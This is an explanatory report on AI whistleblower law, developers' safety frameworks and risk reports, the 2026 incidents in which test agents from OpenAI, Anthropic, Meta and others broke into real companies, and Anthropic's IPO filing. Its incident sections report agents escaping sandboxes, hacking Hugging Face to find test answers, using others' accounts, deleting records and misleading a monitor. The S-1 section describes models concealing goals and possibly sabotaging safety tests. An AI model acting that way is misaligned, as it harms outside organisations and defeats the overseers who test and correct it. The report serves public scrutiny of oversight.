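Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched a tool for reporting concerns securely. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they reported through official channels and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive and relies on its own 1998 act, which casts doubt on Transformer's suggestion that many of the directive's protections remain valid there.

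| Law | People protected | Lawful but dangerous conduct | Telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic | Not protected |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial | Not protected |
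| EU, AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff | Mostly no | Protected under strict conditions |
| Britain, 1998 act | Current and former workers, including agency staff | Yes, for danger to health or safety | Protected under strict conditions |

New York also has an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. It deals mainly with developers' safety plans and incident reports, so section 740 is more useful to staff.

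The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the danger breaks no law. In January 2026, AIWI said the bill had not yet been enacted. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In late 2025, Transformer thought the bill's chances were poor because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. A federal law blocking state regulation could also remove California's protections, since SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

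Existing federal law can help if a concern also involves fraud on investors. But AIWI warns that, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law on tips to the SEC, don't cover people who report only to their employer. An employee who tries the company first may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

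### Three test cases

Suppose a contractor in San Francisco runs safety evaluations for a large developer and finds that it skipped a test promised in its published framework. The developer has probably broken SB 53, and the Attorney General would want to know. But because the contractor isn't an employee, SB 53 wouldn't stop the developer from ending the contract in retaliation. An individual contractor doing the same job in New York would be protected, as would one in Paris if the missed test also breached the EU's AI Act.

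A pretraining researcher might think their company is about to train a far more powerful model that it can't yet secure or control, even though the company has broken neither the law nor its own framework. The researcher probably wouldn't be a covered employee under California's SB 53, because their job is to make the model work, not to assess its dangers. A colleague on the safety team would be covered, and the law counts risks that arise during development, but the danger has to be specific. A test in which the previous model escaped its restrictions might meet that requirement, but Jacob Coxon's forecast that the race could kill everyone within a few years probably wouldn't.

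Moving to Europe might not help the researcher, because the EU's act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, sees a related problem in the United States. He told Transformer that public-health language might cover some catastrophic risks but would apply less clearly to others, such as AI persuasion. This gap is the hardest of the three to close, because a law broad enough to protect every sincere forecast would also cover almost any disagreement about research strategy.

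Finally, a former employee might tell a journalist about a dangerous test result. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law protects disclosures to the press. Even if OpenAI-style silence terms no longer apply, the employee's confidentiality agreement does, so the company could sue. The employee could safely say in general terms that they had lost confidence in the company, as Kokotajlo did, but the journalist would need the test result to check the story. In the EU or Britain, the employee might be protected if they had first gone to a regulator that did nothing. The letter's fourth principle would cover them on similar terms, but only at a company that had adopted it.

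### Developers' objections

According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the developers that have lobbied against bills protecting whistleblowers, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. The bills usually contained many other provisions, so opposing one doesn't prove hostility to whistleblowers. Anthropic criticised the whistleblower section of SB 1047 while supporting the bill, and later backed SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists two industry associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, as opponents.

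The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because a few pages on a training method could be worth billions to a competitor, but it applies mainly to publication. SB 53 protects reports to officials and people inside the company. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state must strongly consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing them on. Federal law already protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. An employee can often report that a test failed without revealing how the model works.

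A better objection is security, since reports on failed safeguards are useful to attackers and a state office may be easier to hack than the developer. Under SB 53, only officials who need to see companies' own reports on internal use can access them, but the law has no such rule for employees' reports to the Attorney General. A strict rule on access and storage would remove much of this risk without weakening anyone's right to report.

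Executives also fear that strong protection would make their companies unmanageable because every lost argument would become a legal case. The requirement of a specific and substantial danger partly addresses this fear, but it also excludes from protection some of the people with the most to say, such as the pretraining researcher.

None of these objections justifies a non-disparagement clause. A confidentiality agreement already covers trade secrets and security details, so a ban on criticism further restricts only the sharing of opinions and facts that are already public. A company that wants protection from false accusations can sue for defamation. Suing is slower and more expensive than buying silence in advance, but the company would have to argue in open court that the accusation was false.

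## What developers publish about the risks of their models

Whistleblowing is rare, so outsiders learn about a model's dangers mainly from what its developer publishes. Developers publish four kinds of risk document, and each commits the company to something different.

A safety framework is a company's promise about what it will do if its models become dangerous. Readers can later check whether the company kept its promise, provided the wording was specific enough. In a system card, the company vouches for the accuracy of its test results for one model at the time of release. The card usually states whether the model crossed any of the framework's thresholds, but the company does not have to argue in it that releasing the model was wise.

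In a risk report, the company states its conclusion about how dangerous its models are, which can be wrong even if every test result is right. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, usually with a cause and a list of fixes, and can show that the company's earlier documents were mistaken.

### From a threat to the remaining risk

A risk report is an argument in several steps, which Anthropic sets out in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first step is to describe a threat, including who might do what harm and how. One threat in the policy is that people with an undergraduate science degree use a model to make a known kind of biological weapon. Another is that a well-funded team uses a model to replace one of the few hundred specialists who could design a new kind of weapon. A model might pose only one of these threats, so each needs its own evidence.

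The developer then asks whether the model is capable of giving that help. Testers usually switch off the safeguards for this step so they can measure the underlying ability. The developer next considers the model's behaviour, meaning what it tends to do when nobody stops it. Behaviour matters most when the threat is the model itself, for example if it might sabotage the training of its successor. The developer then describes its safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, and how well they work. The remaining risk is the danger these safeguards don't remove, and Anthropic also has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify it.

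An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose 200 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon, and a model without safeguards would enable one in 50 of them to succeed, or four a year. A developer that believes its safeguards stop 95% of attempts would expect one success every five years, but if they stop only 80%, the risk is four times as high. Nobody knows the true numbers well, so developers tend to state their conclusions in words such as "low".

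The capability step has been especially hard for biology. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high either, because knowing biology is different from making a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, the company has a more powerful model.

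### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first framework of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

Anthropic's original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause. ASL-3, for instance, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to fill them in as it learned more. In 2025 it still presented the policy as a public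 promise not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

This design appeals because a company decides what it will do before it has a finished model and customers impatient to use it. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop the filters it switched on in May 2025 under ASL-3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP.

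But Anthropic wrote both halves of each commitment and could rewrite them. On 14 May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security half of that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that a trick for getting past the filters could give many people access to an unguarded model, whereas very few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but anyone who had relied on the April text got less protection than it described.

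It also became difficult to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole design with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

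Anthropic said it made the change partly because the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which made them a poor basis for persuading governments and rivals to act. It added that governments had moved slowly anyway, and that the safeguards the old policy implied for later models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report in which the think tank RAND judged that the highest level of security was not yet achievable. Its main argument was that if a careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

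Williams and Freund report another justification, which is that the old policy discouraged honesty because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by a hostile state is now a recommendation for the industry. The implied promise to pause development is gone, apart from some narrower commitments that depend on what competitors do. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It grades its own progress towards these goals but does not commit to reaching them.

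Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. The old promise was weaker than many people believed, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival without equivalent ones was about to pass the same threshold. They prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it would not have kept. But they think a pause would have signalled to the world that the danger was serious, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending the decision to proceed would draw much less attention.

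They are probably right, and the change also gives outsiders more work. Anyone can see when a company breaks a promise to pause, but it takes expertise, time and often unpublished information to notice that a long risk report reaches the wrong conclusion. Anthropic did clarify in April 2026 that it may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and its decision in November to postpone a pretraining run seems to have been such a choice.

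### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, it must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than the models whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed publicly.

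The report must work through the steps from threat to remaining risk, give an overall assessment, and describe noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the previous report. This lets readers notice if Anthropic has quietly dropped a safeguard it promised. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If it decides to go ahead with such a model largely because its own contribution to the risk is small, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

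Anthropic can redact a report to obey the law, to protect its intellectual property, public safety or somebody's privacy, or for other reasons that the policy doesn't list. Version 3.4 of the policy added a requirement to disclose the existence of each redaction. The company also aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general.

The same version no longer requires that all staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted report. At least 200 employees must get it, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It still expects employees who have read the full text to object if the public version is misleading. It would be hard to keep 200 people quiet, but this check depends on their willingness to object.

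Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report if the Trust asks for one, though that review may be private. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust judges that readers cannot assess its conclusions from the public version. A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that has probably helped to double the overall pace of AI progress.

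Version 3.4 also clarified the second of these tests. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress run out, so that the overall pace stays level, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement. The reasoning is coherent, but it means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without automatically triggering an outside review. Anthropic has sought reviews voluntarily, including one by METR.

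### Other developers' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has kept the if-then design. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For each major release, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. Unlike Anthropic, it has no fixed timetable for reporting on all its models together.

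Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also built on thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it. The company also reviews large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research. The framework is vaguer about disclosure. If a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company hasn't dealt with, the company "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities. It publishes system cards, which it calls model cards, but sometimes late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card several weeks later.

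On paper, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's commitments are stricter than Anthropic's current ones, because a firm threshold is easier to enforce than a promise to make good arguments. But both companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold, and they are likely to face the same ambiguity that led Anthropic to change its approach.

Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The company would not release a model it rated high-risk, and would stop developing one it rated critical. xAI's framework of August 2025 is unusual in setting numerical limits. For example, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 requests for dangerous help, and must lie in fewer than half the cases on one honesty test. Outsiders can check such limits more easily than a general promise of adequate safeguards, but a model that lied in 49% of cases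 on the honesty test would still pass it. xAI also publishes model cards, though it published the one for Grok 4 in August 2025, more than a month after releasing the model.

### How the 2026 incidents became public

In incidents in the summer of 2026, models under test entered real companies' systems. Hugging Face, the victim in the best-known case, published the first account of it before OpenAI knew that the agents responsible were its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system earlier that week. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for the test answers.

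OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

In its first post, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it added that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four outside services. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had gained unauthorised internet access in May and that an internal team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did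 not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over a shared internal service, and it shut the service down. It resumed cybersecurity tests two days later.

None of this was in the July posts. OpenAI may have needed weeks to piece the events together, but some of its staff knew about the June alarm that month. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

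Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. Redwood Research says the outside investigators focused on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's handling of the investigation. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of how it missed the warnings.

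OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, found three break-ins by the following day, started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins, which might still be unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

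In that post, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake had left a connection open, and the models had apparently taken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. It regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what the model had written about itself.

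Other parts of the July account also needed correcting. Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. In July the company had been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, but when researchers reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on. The September summary also mentions that one model deleted records at a real company, which the July description of the same incident had left out.

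All these corrections made the incidents look worse. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but they are a good reason to treat a developer's first account as provisional. The follow-up also exposed weaknesses in the company's case that its models are safe. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

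Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had breached another company during testing. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* describes this as the third such case in recent weeks. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a testing partner's error had given the model unintended internet access, and its statement compared the case to "previously reported instances with other companies". That comparison is vague because the earlier instances differed. OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection that was already open.

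The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported an incident. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test, and contained the problem within about an hour. It had run the test 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute reported the incident on 4 August, that Claude Mythos 5 was involved, and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Because the institute published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, readers can calculate that agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs.

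### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large developer.

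SB 53's duty to follow a published framework may not cover everything Anthropic promises in its RSP. The company describes the RSP as voluntary and deals with its legal obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP might therefore embarrass Anthropic without violating that part of the law.

Developers must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the act defines these incidents narrowly, and it isn't clear that the 2026 break-ins at several companies qualified. There is no sign that they killed or injured anyone. OpenAI's agents certainly got around its controls, but the relevant part of the definition requires deception, and lawyers could argue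 about whether the agents deceived the company.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before putting it on the European market, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, but Meta has refused. Under the code, companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to deal with the risk.

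Under both systems, regulators receive more information than the public. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's risk reports seem broadly consistent with what companies must send confidentially to California and, under the code, to the AI Office. If so, rival developers already have to prepare much of the same material and could publish a redacted version with little extra work.

### When withholding is justified

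Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A precise account of how a model escaped its test environment would help other people attack similar systems, at least until someone fixes the flaw. After its agents exploited a software flaw, OpenAI reported it to the software's maker, which is normal practice in computer security. Rivals could also benefit from a description of how a company trains its models. Anthropic withheld most of the records of its incidents in July to protect the affected organisations.

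Companies may also need some privacy to keep their internal risk reports candid. A safety team that expects the public to read all of its report will probably write more guardedly, and the executives who rely on the report will then learn less from it.

Outsiders can't tell a justified redaction from a convenient one. If a developer removes a paragraph for reasons of "public safety", the missing text might explain how to defeat a filter, or it might show that the filter hardly works. Often it would do both. A safeguard's failure is embarrassing for the same reason that it is useful to an attacker, so a company can hide an embarrassing result while giving a truthful reason. Asking developers to list acceptable grounds for redaction, as Anthropic does, can't solve this.

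A company can usually disclose that a safeguard failed, how badly, and whether it has since fixed the problem, without explaining how to make it fail. Facts about the company's own conduct are even safer to publish. Information about when OpenAI's staff received alarms and what they decided to do is of little use to a hacker or a competitor, yet it took the longest to come out.

Developers can also delay publishing a flaw until everyone has repaired it and it is no longer dangerous, rather than refuse to publish it at all. They can also let an independent party read the withheld text, as METR and Redwood Research did for their report on OpenAI. They state, in text reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI redacted nothing "important to our conclusions" beyond what the report marks. A reader who trusts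 the investigators can then trust the redactions, but only for the questions the investigators were allowed to study.

### Models that never leave the company

Decisions to withhold information are hardest to judge when a developer uses a model only internally. The commercial case for secrecy is strongest then, because the model may embody research that rivals haven't matched, and announcing it could encourage them to hurry or thieves to try to steal it. The model also has no customers who need a system card. But outsiders can learn about it only from the developer, whereas thousands of people look for faults in a released model and some publish what they find.

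Some of the most serious risks also arise inside the company. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model will mostly involve systems used within AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. A prototype that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish a report on that model before using it, and the public learned about the prototype because it attacked another company.

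Anthropic's policy goes further than the law here, but leaves the company a lot of discretion. A risk report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes such a determination between reports and has not yet publicly analysed comparable risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

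In February, version 3.0 required Anthropic to cover internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Now the company compares internal models with whatever an earlier risk report covered, which may include a powerful internal model. If a spring report describes such a model, and by autumn the company is using another that is about equally dangerous, the autumn report could leave both out, even if they are far more dangerous than any public model. This avoids repetition, but someone who reads only the latest report might not realise that these models exist.

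The policy also applies to models that Anthropic has "deployed" internally, but it may not cover a prototype that breaks out while researchers are still testing it, as OpenAI's did. The 30-day limit has a similar weakness. It runs from the day the company decides that a model is significantly riskier, so a company that is slow to decide gets more time. Starting the 30 days when a model first gets broad access to the company's systems, for testing or for work, would remove most of that discretion, though it would also lead to some reports on models that turn out to be unremarkable.

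## What investors are told

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the company to possible buyers. SEC staff review it and can ask for changes, but they don't vouch for it. The cover of the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

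A prospectus must describe the material risks of buying the shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, American courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effects would be. Most buyers would want to know about a 1% chance of losing $500 billion, which is an expected loss of $5 billion, but a 90% chance of losing $1 million would hardly matter at a company of Anthropic's size.

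Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it omitted a fact. They don't have to prove intent to deceive. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A serious omission could therefore cost the company billions, whereas the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

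This liability makes companies wary of reassuring claims. It also encourages them to list as many risks as their lawyers can identify, since omitting one could lead to a lawsuit and including it adds only a few lines. The presence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks the event is likely.

Statements about what has already happened are more informative than warnings about what may happen. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Alphabet of warning investors about possible privacy failures without disclosing one it had already found. A company can be sued for presenting a past event as hypothetical, so its lawyers have a reason to disclose that the event occurred.

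### The warnings in Anthropic's S-1

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and about 30% of its 240,000 words (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Much of the section covers ordinary matters such as competition and regulation. Huxiu's Chinese summary, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), counts nine items on safety, six of them about AI itself.

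*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) gives the filing's most quoted sentence in full. In it, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic doesn't say there whether its management shares the concern, but it does say directly that AI systems might take harmful actions on their own and on a large scale because of misalignment or a tendency to preserve themselves.

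The warnings about Anthropic's own work are more specific. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic warns that it could lose visibility into its own operations, and that a misaligned model could undermine this research or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. For example, Claude might write a test of whether its successor hides its goals. If Claude were misaligned, it could make the test too easy to pass, and engineers who no longer read most of the code might not notice.

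Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warns that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". The company's risk reports rely on such measurements for their conclusions about misalignment, so the evidence for its models' safety could weaken as the models become more capable.

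It calls its safeguards "incomplete" and says they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also says its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Once insurance ran out, victims could claim only against the company's own assets. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so victims or governments would have to bear the rest of the cost.

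Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, but will admit embedded evaluators (outside reviewers with access close to an employee's) whether or not other companies do. He also reads it as saying that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, shareholders are funding the process that many of the company's critics most want to restrict.

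Anthropic amended the filing about a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment added text on AI safety and listed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Only A and N carry a right to the company's profits.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
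|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

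Even if all public shareholders agree, they can't outvote the founders. Wise points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the controlling vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, that vote follows the split among Class A shareholders.

According to Lichtenberg, each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. The founders therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic together, but they control just over half the general vote. Issuing more shares won't dilute their control, which ends once the number of them in the founders' company has been below three for 90 days.

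The Trust's power is narrower but does not expire. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If they disliked a release, they could only advise the board or replace the directors they had chosen.

Anthropic says the Trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects. When the company filed, the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, so they would probably depend on others to explain a disputed test result.

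Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic seems to have given its employees a formal say in a similar dispute. That could protect the company from foolish trustees, but also protect the founders from trustees with good reason to remove the chief executive.

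### When an objection costs money

Unlike shareholders in an ordinary listed company, Anthropic's shareholders could not try to vote out the directors if they objected to a three-month delay to fix a fault that an alignment researcher had found. Delaware law also gives the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic wide latitude in weighing profit against its public purpose, so they could lawfully accept a large loss.

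These arrangements protect the decision-makers but not the researcher, who still has to persuade them. They also leave the commercial pressure in place. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, more than 12 times higher than a year earlier. Its computing commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that level. The company may well grow enough to meet them, but only if customers keep buying its newest models. The founders and many employees also own shares, and most of them presumably want those shares to rise.

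Before it listed, Anthropic accepted a commercial cost on principle by refusing to give the US military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. In the S-1, Anthropic warns that the dispute could drive customers away even if it wins in court.

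Anthropic's first test as a listed company came on 30 November, eleven days after trading began, when Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the next pretraining run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought the delay prudent or too short to matter. They may also have valued Anthropic's technology more highly because of rumours over the weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption. One morning's price isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and it is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

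### What the company says elsewhere

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. His original remark, in a 2023 podcast interview, was about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which is broader than extinction. On either reading, it is much more alarming than a statement that concerns exist "within our organization", which would be accurate even if only one junior employee were worried. At Anthropic, the people with concerns include the chief executive and Evan Hubinger, whose own estimate for the next decade is above 10%.

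Anthropic's statements about recursive self-improvement also differ in emphasis. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company warned that the process might make humans more likely to lose control of AI. Stan's *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026) reports that Anthropic also called for a global mechanism for pausing development. In November, Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself.

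A company that wants a rule to slow everyone doesn't contradict itself by racing until there is one. But an investor who reads that Anthropic's business depends on closing the loop will expect something different from a voter who reads that Anthropic wants the loop restricted. Amodei also promised in his November essay that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, which any shareholder would find important.

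The public has received more detail on oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how well the company can oversee its AI agents. Figures like these, repeated over time, would show whether the loss of visibility described in the S-1 was happening.

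### Is the filing too mild?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and by treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In Mowshowitz's view, the company wants the prestige of a grand mission while sounding like a normal business. Mowshowitz also thinks it understates how much it is willing to give up for safety, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) credits it with doing admirable things "at substantial cost".

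The best argument for leaving Amodei's estimate out of the S-1 is that a prospectus is a poor place for a personal forecast. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincerely held opinion in a registration statement can create liability if the company leaves out important facts about its basis, and nobody can give a solid basis for an estimate of 10% or 25%. Amodei's estimate was also already public, and the S-1 contains damaging admissions about safeguards and measurement that a company set on hiding the danger would have left out.

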